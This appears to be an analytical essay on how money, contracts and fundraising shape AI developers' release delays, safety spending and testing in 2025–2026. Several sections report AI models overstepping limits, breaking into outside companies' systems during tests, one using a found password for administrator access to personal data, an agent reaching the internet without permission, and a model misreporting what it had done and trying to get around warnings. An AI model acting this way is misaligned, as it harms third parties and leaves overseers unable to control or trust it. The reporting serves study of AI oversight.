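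A Chinese developer can still lose customers to other Chinese developers. Companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek compete hard on price, and several of them give their models away. The Chinese market is protected only from foreign competitors, so it gives Chinese developers as a group more slack than it gives any one of them. Alibaba and ByteDance can also pay for their AI work with income from large older businesses in online shopping and social media. A start-up that sells only AI models has no such income, and may be under as much pressure as an independent American developer without large reserves.

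### Government contracts and the Pentagon dispute

Governments can give developers secure income because they sign long contracts and rarely go bankrupt. By July 2025, the US Department of Defense had awarded contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that allow it to spend up to $200 million on each, though it can spend much less.

When Anthropic won its $200 million contract, the sum was significant, equal to about 17% of its revenue for the first half of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was earning that much in about 26 hours, and its computing commitments for the following year came to nearly $200 million a day. For Google, the sum was always negligible. These awards are far too small to give a leading developer meaningful slack, though they can lead to larger contracts and may reassure other customers.

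The buffers were also less secure than they looked. In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human making the decision. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. The label can prevent other defence contractors from using the supplier's products in their military work.

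Anthropic challenged the designation in court. According to AllMind, a judge ruled on 27 August 2026 that the designation was unlawful retaliation. Even if the ruling stands, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy anything from Anthropic, so the company could still lose the income.

The dispute could have cost Anthropic much more than the contract was worth, since many large companies work for the Pentagon and might have stopped using Claude to avoid trouble. No such loss is visible in the company's total revenue, which more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026. But revenue might have grown faster without the dispute, and customers who stayed away can't be identified from the total.

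To keep the Pentagon as a customer, Anthropic would have had to relax its limits on how people use its models, which directly concern safety. It could afford to refuse because the contract was a small part of its income. We can't know whether it would have refused if the Pentagon had provided half of its revenue, but the pressure to agree would have been much greater. Slack from a single powerful customer may therefore give a developer more money for safety work but less freedom to decide what counts as safe use.

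The table shows how easily someone else can take away each source of funds. By this measure, cash from shareholders is the most secure, while independent developers' largest sources of income are among the least secure.

| Developer | Source of slack | Size | How secure it is | Offsetting commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Cash, including the listing | About $249 billion before fees | High, since shareholders can't withdraw it | $900.9 billion by 2045, of which $70.7 billion is due in the first year |
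| Anthropic | Revenue from customers | $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | Low, since about 80% depended on usage in the first half of the year | The same commitments |
| OpenAI | Investors | $122 billion raised in March 2026 (reported); cash balance not public | High for money already received, lower for new funding | About $45 billion for servers in 2026 (reported), and $300 billion to Oracle |
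| OpenAI | Revenue from customers | Very roughly $50 billion a year in mid-2026 (inferred from an estimate) | Unclear, since its contracts are not public | The same commitments |
| Google | Advertising and cloud contracts | Over $200 billion a year from advertising, and a cloud backlog of over $460 billion | High for a delay of months, lower if its AI falls behind for years | Data centres, and shared dependence on Anthropic's growth |
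| Meta | Advertising | Over $150 billion a year | High for a delay of months | Spending plans for which it sought up to $95 billion from investors |
| xAI | SpaceX's listing and older businesses | $75 billion from the listing | High for the cash | $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers |
| xAI | Anthropic's payments to SpaceX | About $37 billion a year from December 2026 | Low, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 | The cost of supplying the capacity |
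| Chinese developers | Home market and, for some, older businesses | No comparable total | High against American rivals, low against each other | Vary widely between companies |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | US defence contracts of 2025 | Up to $200 million each | Low, and conditional on terms of use | Few |

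## Release decisions set beside the finances behind them

Most leading developers could afford to hold back a finished model for several months. Some have done so, while others with as much money or more have hurried to release theirs. Almost everything outsiders know about the reasons comes from the developers, so it helps to compare each stated reason with explanations the developer didn't offer.

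### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released one. It presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, but let the public try only limited demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two weeks later, CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, had told employees that wrong answers carried more "reputational risk" for Google than for a small start-up, so it had to move more cautiously.

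Google was also by far the richer company. Its parent, Alphabet, held about $115 billion in cash and securities it could quickly sell, whereas OpenAI depended on Microsoft for most of its money. The developer with more slack waited longer to release. But Google had a commercial reason to wait as well, since a chatbot could draw people away from its search advertising.

Google's restraint ended within weeks of ChatGPT's release. According to the New York Times, its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022. The company announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. A promotional example contained an error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after people noticed. Google still opened Bard to the American and British public on 21 March. Bloomberg later reported that a manager had overruled colleagues whose risk evaluation found Bard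 unready. The manager said that she had passed their concerns to senior leaders and that those leaders had made the decision.

Alphabet's cash hardly changed between November and March, so a change in financial slack can't explain the reversal. In the testing model's terms, its assets stayed the same while its cost of delay rose sharply. Its money may still have helped with both decisions, since search revenue supported the company while Google waited and then covered the cost of a free chatbot.

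### Less time for testers at OpenAI

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check new models, when it used to give them months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in 2023. Some people testing o3, a model due out that month, had less than a week. One tester told the newspaper that testing had revealed some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made its checks more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

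OpenAI announced a funding round of up to $40 billion eleven days before the report. It had far less money when it tested GPT-4, but it spent longer on testing then.

This doesn't show that OpenAI's $40 billion round shortened the tests. The testers were describing a practice already in place when OpenAI announced the round, and most of the money had yet to arrive. OpenAI also faced more rivals than in 2022 and released models more often. A model that differs only a little from the last one may take less time to test, but that wouldn't explain a cut from months to days for a model with new abilities.

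### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. According to SiliconANGLE, it was the first model that could automatically find many severe software vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted those organisations to repair their software before criminals had a similar tool. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) describes how the company extended access on 2 June to about 150 more organisations, in sectors such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic warned at the time that other developers might release equally capable models within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without similar safeguards.

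Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, the Tech Trenches blog post that reports this, is hostile to Anthropic but accepts that the four-month delay happened.

When Anthropic decided not to release a model it considered too dangerous, investors had valued the company at about $380 billion and it was reportedly preparing to list its shares. Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, called the decision unusual for such a company but thought it could benefit the company in the long run. A developer that sells to banks and hospitals gains from a reputation for care, and a model too dangerous to sell also shows how skilled its engineers are.

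Anthropic may also have delayed a general release of Mythos because of cost. According to MediaPost, the company's draft announcement, which leaked before the launch, described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. Anthropic was short of computing capacity, so a wide launch might have displaced customers of its cheaper models. The company would then have had a reason to wait even if Mythos had been harmless, like the developer in the earlier example that waits for running costs to fall.

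The delay doesn't seem to have hurt sales much. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, when most customers couldn't use Mythos. It might have grown faster with Mythos on sale, but the company never had to draw on its reserves to make up for lost income.

Anthropic also withheld a later model. In August it disclosed that it had a stronger system, called Model 2, and no current plans to release it externally, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Its own staff used Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. A developer that withholds a model this way loses the revenue from selling it but can still use it to build the next one, which offsets some of the loss. Withholding the model protects the public from misuse by customers but doesn't reduce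 the risks from the developer's own use. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably reach human-level AI first if its rivals slowed down and it didn't pause internally.

### Break-ins during tests, and a delay in training

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests. Its staff found the break-ins by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. An error in tests run with an outside partner had left the models connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* summarises further details from Anthropic's October prospectus. Four models had reached real systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One of them, given an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to gain administrator access,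 changed settings and opened someone's personal data.

Anthropic then suspended some security tests that it normally runs before a release. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and learns from a score. The incidents clearly prompted both steps. But suspending tests makes a release safer only if the developer delays the release until they resume, because otherwise it knows less about the model it launches.

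The prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining a new base model by more than a month to better protect its models' weights from theft. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and the weights are the numbers a model learns from it. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The weights are also Anthropic's most valuable property, so it would have had reason to guard them even if it cared only about profit.

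On 30 November, eleven days after the listing, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay.

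Tech Trenches treats the two announcements as describing the same delay, which is probably right, although Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed it. If so, Anthropic made the decision by 26 October, before it could have received the money from the listing. It may have expected that money, but it already had ample cash.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay put half of it at risk. The AI evaluation organisation METR has estimated that Anthropic now improves its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that pace, Anthropic gives up as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have in a twelve-week delay in 2025.

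But the delay may have cost little money in the short term. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic could also have used the chips reserved for pretraining to serve customers, and rented less of the expensive capacity it gets at short notice. Whether it did is not public. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders also can't confirm the original start date, but it believes Anthropic moved something, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

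Amodei's essay also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The pause has no fixed end date. It came three weeks after Anthropic launched two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. The rise added nearly $200 billion to the value of its outstanding shares, compared with about $8 billion for six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Funds that track the MSCI stock indexes had to buy the shares that same day, as Tech Trenches notes. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a weekend of rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI against encryption, which could have attracted buyers even if they were false. Shareholders did not punish the delay, but it's hard to conclude that they rewarded it, which would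 make caution a way to gain financial slack instead of using it up.

### The model OpenAI held back and the one it sold

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August it paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, then launched it in early September. On 20 September an agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) got onto the internet without permission and ran for about two and a half hours. OpenAI responded by partially pausing training again, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

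On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was abandoning the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave Zeff two reasons (*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The new model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

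A company that cared only about its customers might have made the same decision as OpenAI. A firm that hires an assistant to handle its files won't want one that hides its mistakes and exceeds its instructions. In Tsoy's model, a provider has a reason to fix this sort of fault because buyers will pay for the repair. OpenAI's decision is therefore weaker evidence of concern for outsiders than withholding a model that customers would have liked.

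A day later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* describes the model as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, for a fifth of the price. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, compared with $10 and $50 for Astra. (A token is a short piece of text.) OpenAI therefore had something new to offer in the week it cancelled its best model. But a customer who moves from Astra to Sol must use five times as many tokens to bring in the same revenue, so Sol protects OpenAI's customer base better than its income.

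GPT-6.1 Sol was safer than the Sol model it replaced but less safe than GPT-6 Astra in two tests reported in Digital Trends' *OpenAI's new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*. In a stress test of computer use, the new Sol failed 4.3% of the time, the previous Sol 17.4% and Astra 2.4%. In a test of how often models try to get around warnings, the new Sol did so 23.5% of the time, the previous Sol 64.4% and Astra 17.4%. Any customers who switched from Astra to the new Sol to save money therefore moved to a model with slightly worse safety results.

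OpenAI was seeking investment at the time. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) recounts that in October, sources told Reuters the company was hurrying to secure investors before Anthropic's listing. They also said OpenAI had told investors that Astra had sped up its growth, to $50 billion in annualised revenue. Another break-in could have frightened investors more than a missed launch, so cancelling Astra's successor during the fundraising was not necessarily a financial risk taken out of conviction.

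Altman said he had ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 so that it could put safety first without the pressures of being a newly public company. If that was his reason, OpenAI turned down a source of financial slack because of the pressures that would come with it. Technology share prices became very volatile that autumn, though, so waiting may also have made financial sense.

### Meta, Google and xAI

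In August, a Meta model, Muse, hacked another company after Irregular, an outside testing firm, mistakenly left the model connected to the internet. In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Meta can easily afford a delay of weeks because of its advertising income, but the August incident is an obvious alternative explanation for the delay. A company whose model lags behind its rivals' may also want extra time to improve it.

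Google has at least as much slack as Meta and had a similar incident, but it behaved differently. Its Gemini model broke into three companies during a test in May 2026. KTVU reports that Google disclosed this on 18 September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released from mid-October to 18 November, though its publisher, Freedom Bunker, is a partisan site and a weak source. Google did take some precautions, such as restricting access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced that model on 30 September. It may also have lengthened its tests without telling anyone, and it had five months between the break-ins and the first of these releases.

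xAI provides the clearest case of a well-funded developer that released without documentation. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, about a week after news that it had raised $10 billion in debt and equity. The day before the launch, an existing version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X. xAI went ahead, and it published no system card, the document in which developers usually describe a model's risks and test results, until late August. Safety researchers at rival companies criticised the omission.

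However, xAI was reportedly spending about $1 billion a month, so its $10 billion round would last only about ten months. About half of the round was debt, so xAI may have been in a hurry despite raising so much. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later, a gap that a shortage of money doesn't explain. Google called the initial release experimental.

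### Anthropic's releases beside its fundraising

Anthropic raised money so often in 2026 that its funding and release dates look like a test of how funding affects releases. The table shows the main events but leaves out several smaller releases.

| Date in 2026 | Financing | Release or delay |
|---|---|---|
| February | Raises $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion | Starts to hold back Mythos |
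| April | Amazon invests $5 billion | Gives Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| May | Announces a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion | Keeps Mythos limited |
| 1–2 June | Files confidentially for a listing | Extends Mythos to about 150 more organisations |
| Later in June | None | Releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then has to suspend them |
| August | None | Discloses that it won't release Model 2 for now |
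| 22 September | Prepares its listing | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 26 October | Publishes its prospectus | Discloses the training delay |
| 9 November | Markets its shares | Releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Lists and raises $107 billion in total | None |
| 30 November | None | Announces the six-week training delay and pauses general releases |

Tech Trenches argues from similar dates that every warning from Anthropic this year came close to a product launch or a financing event, though it admits that it can't prove anyone planned this. With so many events, some will fall close together by chance. The table has six financing events: three investments, two filings and the listing. The days within ten days of at least one of these events make up about a third of the time from January to November. Five releases on randomly chosen dates would therefore have about an 87% chance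 of including at least one that close to a financing event.

The order of events doesn't establish the cause either. A powerful new model attracts investors and also worries safety testers, so it could lead to both a funding round and a delay even if the money had no effect on the delay. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion while it was withholding Mythos from most customers, perhaps partly because investors knew Mythos existed. Managers can also act on money they expect. If Anthropic's managers were confident in October that the listing would succeed, they could have delayed training because of cash that didn't arrive until November.

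More money did not bring longer delays. Anthropic held back Mythos for about four months, and for most of that time it probably had well under $100 billion. After the listing, with around $249 billion, it announced a six-week training delay. The comparison is rough because the first decision concerned a finished model and the second a model that didn't exist yet, and because the new pause in general releases could still last longer than four months.

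### Slack, incidents and substitute products

Developers may have delayed releases because financial slack allowed them to, because incidents forced them to, or because they had other products to sell and so lost little revenue by waiting. We can test these explanations crudely by comparing the developers in the cases above that waited with those that didn't.

| Decision | Money | Incident shortly before | Other products to sell | Outcome |
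|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot, 2022 | Ample | None known | Search | Waited |
| Google's Bard, early 2023 | Ample | None known | Search, now under threat | Hurried |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | About ten months of new runway | Yes | Older Grok models | Hurried |
| Anthropic's Mythos, February to June 2026 | Ample | None disclosed | Older Claude models | Waited |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Ample for a year | Yes | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Cancelled |
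| Google's Gemini 4 models, autumn 2026 | Ample | Yes | Search and cloud services | Released |
| Anthropic's next model, autumn 2026 | Ample | Yes, but not the reason according to Amodei | Models released that autumn | Delayed training |

Ample money didn't guarantee a delay, since Google had plenty each time it hurried a release. But every developer that waited also had ample money, so slack could be necessary for a delay. The table can't show whether it is, because it includes no developer that was truly short of money. A start-up with three months of runway that waited for its testers would probably not make the news, and one that ran out of money before releasing its model would have no release to study.

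An incident was neither necessary nor sufficient for a developer to delay a release. Google in 2022 and Anthropic with Mythos waited without one, and xAI released Grok 4 a day after one. Incidents best explain the pauses in tests and training, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused soon after break-ins and stopped the activities that had led to them. Financial slack seems to have mattered less in those pauses, since a developer can hardly keep running a test that breaks into other companies' computers, however much money it has.

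Every developer had something else to sell, so having another product predicts little. How close a substitute that product is may matter more. GPT-6.1 Sol was new and nearly as good as the existing flagship, which must have softened the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra. Google's search business stopped being a safe alternative once ChatGPT threatened it. In the testing model, a close substitute has the same effect as a lower cost of delay. It also lets a developer with little cash wait, so if substitutes explain most of the delays, more funding wouldn't lead to many more delays.

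Government intervention is another explanation for delays. In the summer, Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with American export controls. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and divided it into restricted tiers after officials found that it had similar capabilities. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes both cases. Neither case shows what the developers would have chosen on their own, and later voluntary delays may partly have been attempts to avoid more such orders.

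In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had "tried to prioritize caution over speed and prudence over profit". The blogger thezvi gives a more mixed account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. The cases fit thezvi's description better. The Mythos decision probably reduced Anthropic's lead, the suspended tests were nearly unavoidable, and the new models came out in November, in time for the listing.

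### A study that could separate them

Researchers could compare how long developers wait before and after their funding changes for reasons unrelated to their models. The outcome to measure would be D, the number of days between the end of a model's training and its general release. For each release, they would estimate

D = developer's usual wait + industry's usual wait at that time + β·(F·S) + γ·I + δ·P

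F is the share of a developer's spending that depends on outside investors. It would be close to 0 for Google and much higher for an independent developer. S is an unexpected change in how easily companies can raise money, and it is positive when raising money becomes easier. I is 1 if the developer has had a recent incident, and P is 1 if it already sells a close substitute. Both are 0 otherwise.

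The coefficients β, γ and δ measure how many days each factor adds. If β is 20, a favourable change of size 1 makes a developer that relies entirely on outside funding wait 20 days longer than one that needs none. A negative β would mean easier money speeds up releases. If incidents or substitutes cause the delays, β should be close to zero and γ or δ should be large.

To test whether funding affects release dates, researchers would need changes in funding that were unrelated to AI. The Paypers reports that the Nasdaq 100's 6.4% fall on 5 November 2026 made investors less generous towards Anthropic. But if worries about AI contributed to the fall, developers would also have expected lower sales, which could affect their release dates directly. A surprise decision on interest rates would be a better test. The listing of SpaceX, xAI's parent, could also be useful, because it raised money partly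 because of the company's rockets and satellites.

Some of the break-ins happened because tests that should have been offline were connected to the internet by mistake. If such mistakes occur more or less at random across developers, researchers could also compare the next releases of affected and unaffected developers. They would have to account for the models' own behaviour, since only some models would misuse an open connection.

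Even a well-designed study would need a lot of releases. Suppose waits typically vary by 30 days around their average, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a two-week difference between two equal-sized groups of releases, at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need about 72 releases in each group. Five developers each making six important releases a year would take almost five years to produce all 144, and the way developers test models would probably change completely in that time.

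Competition makes the comparison harder. If a fall in the stock market leaves OpenAI and Anthropic short of money and they rush releases, Google may rush its own in response. Google would then no longer show how a developer behaves when funding stays the same, and the estimated effect of the shortage would be too close to zero.

The greatest obstacle is that developers rarely publish the date they finish training a model. Outsiders see only the release, so they can't tell a long testing period from a slow training run. METR's staff spent about eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and OpenAI has promised to admit outside evaluators too. Evaluators with such access could record when training ends, when testing starts and which release date managers had planned before any new funding arrived.

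## What developers spend on safety and testing

Developers keep almost all records of their safety spending private, and the few published figures measure different things. This makes it hard to tell whether richer developers spend more on safety, though that should still be easier to establish than why they delayed a release, because spending leaves records.

### What companies disclose

American accounting rules require listed companies to report their research and development costs, but not how much of the money goes to safety. For 2024, Alphabet reported about $49 billion and Meta about $44 billion. Alphabet's total includes self-driving cars and Meta's includes virtual-reality headsets, so neither total is useful for estimating what the company spends on AI safety.

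Anthropic reported operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025 in its draft prospectus, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. The Indian Express pointed out that the draft gave no figure for safety research, and its later article about the public version (The Indian Express, 2026) mentions none either. Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors, who may not want to hear that safety is expensive. Thezvi thinks Anthropic downplays its willingness to pay real costs for safety in the document. When Anthropic writes for the general public, it has reason to make its safety work look as large as possible.

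Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the most direct figure. In the week of 13 to 20 July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of the computing capacity it used for AI research and development to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of such work.

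Safety's share of the research that AI agents carry out was about 12%. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* combines the two figures into a range of 6% to 12%, but the 6% is a share of all research, while the 12% is a share of only the agents' research. If Anthropic used 1,000 chips for research and agents directed the work on 200 of them, safety would get 60 chips overall, including 24 of the agents' 200.

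At 6% of research and development computing, safety work would have used roughly $430 million of Anthropic's computing in the third quarter of 2026, when the company's total computing bill was about $9.8 billion. Tom's Hardware's estimates imply that nearly three quarters of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of the year went to something other than serving customers. The $430 million figure assumes that this share held in the third quarter, that all of it was research and development, and that the July week was typical. It excludes salaries.

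One week may well be unusual. Safety research tends to need less computing than large training runs, so its share of computing will be low in any week with a large run under way, even if the safety teams get all the computing they ask for. Anthropic calls its figures conservative and says computing is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on people, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

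An advantage of measuring computing is that outsiders can check it. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic's description of it as "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". The total is easier to verify than the share used for safety, since someone has to decide which jobs count as safety work. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

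Anthropic also intends to update the figures regularly. Because the July figure predates its stock-market listing, a later one would let readers compare the company before and after it received money from the listing. But Anthropic expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together, so a higher share in 2027 might not result from the extra cash.

Other developers' statements are harder to use. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their team had grown by 39% the year before and by 37% so far that year. That nearly doubled the team, but growth rates don't show what share of the company's researchers worked on safety. Meta said in 2021 that it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016, but much of that work involved moderating its social networks. Comparable figures for Meta's AI models, or for xAI, are hard to find.

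### When the amount grows and the share shrinks

Suppose a developer's total spending rises from $1 billion to $10 billion in two years, while its safety spending rises from $100 million to $500 million. The company can truthfully announce that it spends five times as much on safety, even though safety's share of its total spending has halved, from 10% to 5%.

Which figure matters more depends on how fast the safety work grows. Once a team has developed a test for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, it can reuse much of that test on later models. For work like this, the amount spent matters more, and $500 million buys much more than $100 million did.

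Other safety work grows with the business. Suppose the developer's $100 million was enough in the first year to test four models at $25 million each. If it now has ten models to test, and each costs $75 million because more capable models need longer tests, it needs $750 million, and its $500 million covers only two thirds of the work. Pay can also rise, and if it doubles, five times the money hires only two and a half times as many safety researchers.

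The share of additional spending that went to safety is a more useful measure of the effect of financial slack. Total spending rose by $9 billion, and $400 million of that, or 4.4%, went to safety, which is a smaller fraction than the developer had spent on safety before. Even this doesn't show that slack caused the increase in safety spending, because a new law or a serious incident might have led the developer to spend the extra $400 million anyway.

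### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the following four years to a new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The team was to find ways for humans to control AI systems much smarter than themselves.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to 20% of the chips it had secured by July 2023, so new money would not increase the promised amount. If the company had secured 100,000 chips by then, the pledge would cover 20,000 of them, which would be only 2% of the total if it later had a million.

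Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, told the magazine that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

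A shortage of cash doesn't explain this well. Microsoft had agreed to a multibillion-dollar investment in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion, and OpenAI's revenue was growing fast. But chips were hard to get at any price, and OpenAI also needed them to serve ChatGPT's users and train new models. The company had financial slack but little spare computing capacity. Its managers decided how to divide the capacity it had. More money might have eased the shortage eventually, once suppliers could deliver more chips.

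### Work that also helps sales

Much of what developers call safety spending would make sense even if they cared only about profit. Guarding a model's weights against theft and improving its reliability are two examples. A more reliable model makes fewer dangerous mistakes and helps the developer keep more customers.

One way to separate commercial spending from spending for the public's benefit is to estimate how much a purely commercial developer would have spent. Suppose a company spends $200 million on security and would have spent $150 million just to protect its trade secrets and its customers' data. It spends the other $50 million for other people's sake. If the company grows and the commercial part rises to $400 million, its security budget will more than double, to $450 million, without any increase in that $50 million. The public may still be safer, but because the company grew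 rather than because slack made it more generous.

In 2026, Anthropic reportedly moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the move involved nearly 3% of its staff. Outsiders can't tell how much of this was safety work in the narrower sense without knowing how many engineers went to each area. Reliability work can mean keeping Claude online when demand is high, and business customers insist on privacy.

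The move still meant giving up the product work these engineers had been doing, a loss that wouldn't appear in a safety budget because Anthropic was already paying them. Although the company had more than $100 billion in cash, it found the people by taking them off other projects. Money had become much more plentiful relative to staff. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, while its headcount was only 2.7 times as high, according to growth rates reported by Financial Express.

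Monitoring of AI agents is another mixed case. It might catch an agent trying to escape human control, but Anthropic would also want it to stop agents from deleting its files. Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. The company checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, according to Mint. About 50 a week reach human reviewers, which ten people could handle even if each transcript took a full day.

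### Income from customers who break the rules

Safety can reduce a developer's income as well as add to its spending. A developer gives up sales when it withholds a model or blocks a paying customer.

Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found had broken its usage policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.66 billion and $2.33 billion, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026), which cites the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Anthropic says it needs time to investigate, and it keeps collecting payments until it restricts or blocks an account.

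Anthropic has already received this money, so the figure gives an idea of what faster enforcement would cost. If a developer takes three months to block a customer who pays $10,000 a month, blocking the customer after one month instead would reduce revenue by $20,000. Profit would fall by much less if the developer could sell the freed capacity to someone else.

Not all of this revenue came from dangerous customers. The violations include reselling access without permission and using Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, such as Russia, so a student in Moscow who uses Claude for homework would count as a violator. But the estimate leaves out violators whom Anthropic hasn't found.

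Even so, the sum is large compared with Anthropic's operating loss of about $1.26 billion over the same nine months. Without any revenue from these customers, and with the same costs, the loss would have more than doubled. Anthropic had enough cash to absorb that, but a developer with only enough cash for three months would have a strong reason to investigate slowly.

Sostav reports that Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September and blocked many Russian accounts in October. The company had plenty of money by then, which fits the idea that financial slack makes enforcement easier. But it was also about to list its shares and had to describe the problem to investors, so it had a reason to act regardless of its reserves.

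### Testers outside the companies

Independent organisations also test new models, and some of them were short of time and computing capacity in 2026 while developers were raising record sums. In late July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to examine a model before its release, down from weeks. Many had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer capped their usage.

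A cap on requests can limit how much testing is done before a release. For example, suppose a tester wants to give a model 10,000 tasks that take 200 requests each. The developer allows 100 requests a minute, shared equally by four testers. Each tester can then send 36,000 requests a day, so this one needs about eight weeks to finish. If the release is a week away, the tester will complete only about an eighth of the tasks. Doubling the tester's budget would not help, but the developer could let the tester finish in time by raising the cap eightfold.

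Tests have also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a hacking test, using serious software flaws that nobody has made public. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and rival buyers include the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 50 of them would cost $2.5 million to $5 million. That is a lot for a small testing company, but Anthropic earned about $185 million a day in the third quarter. One developer dismissed Canal's concern and suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet, which would be free for the developer but could put other people's systems at risk.

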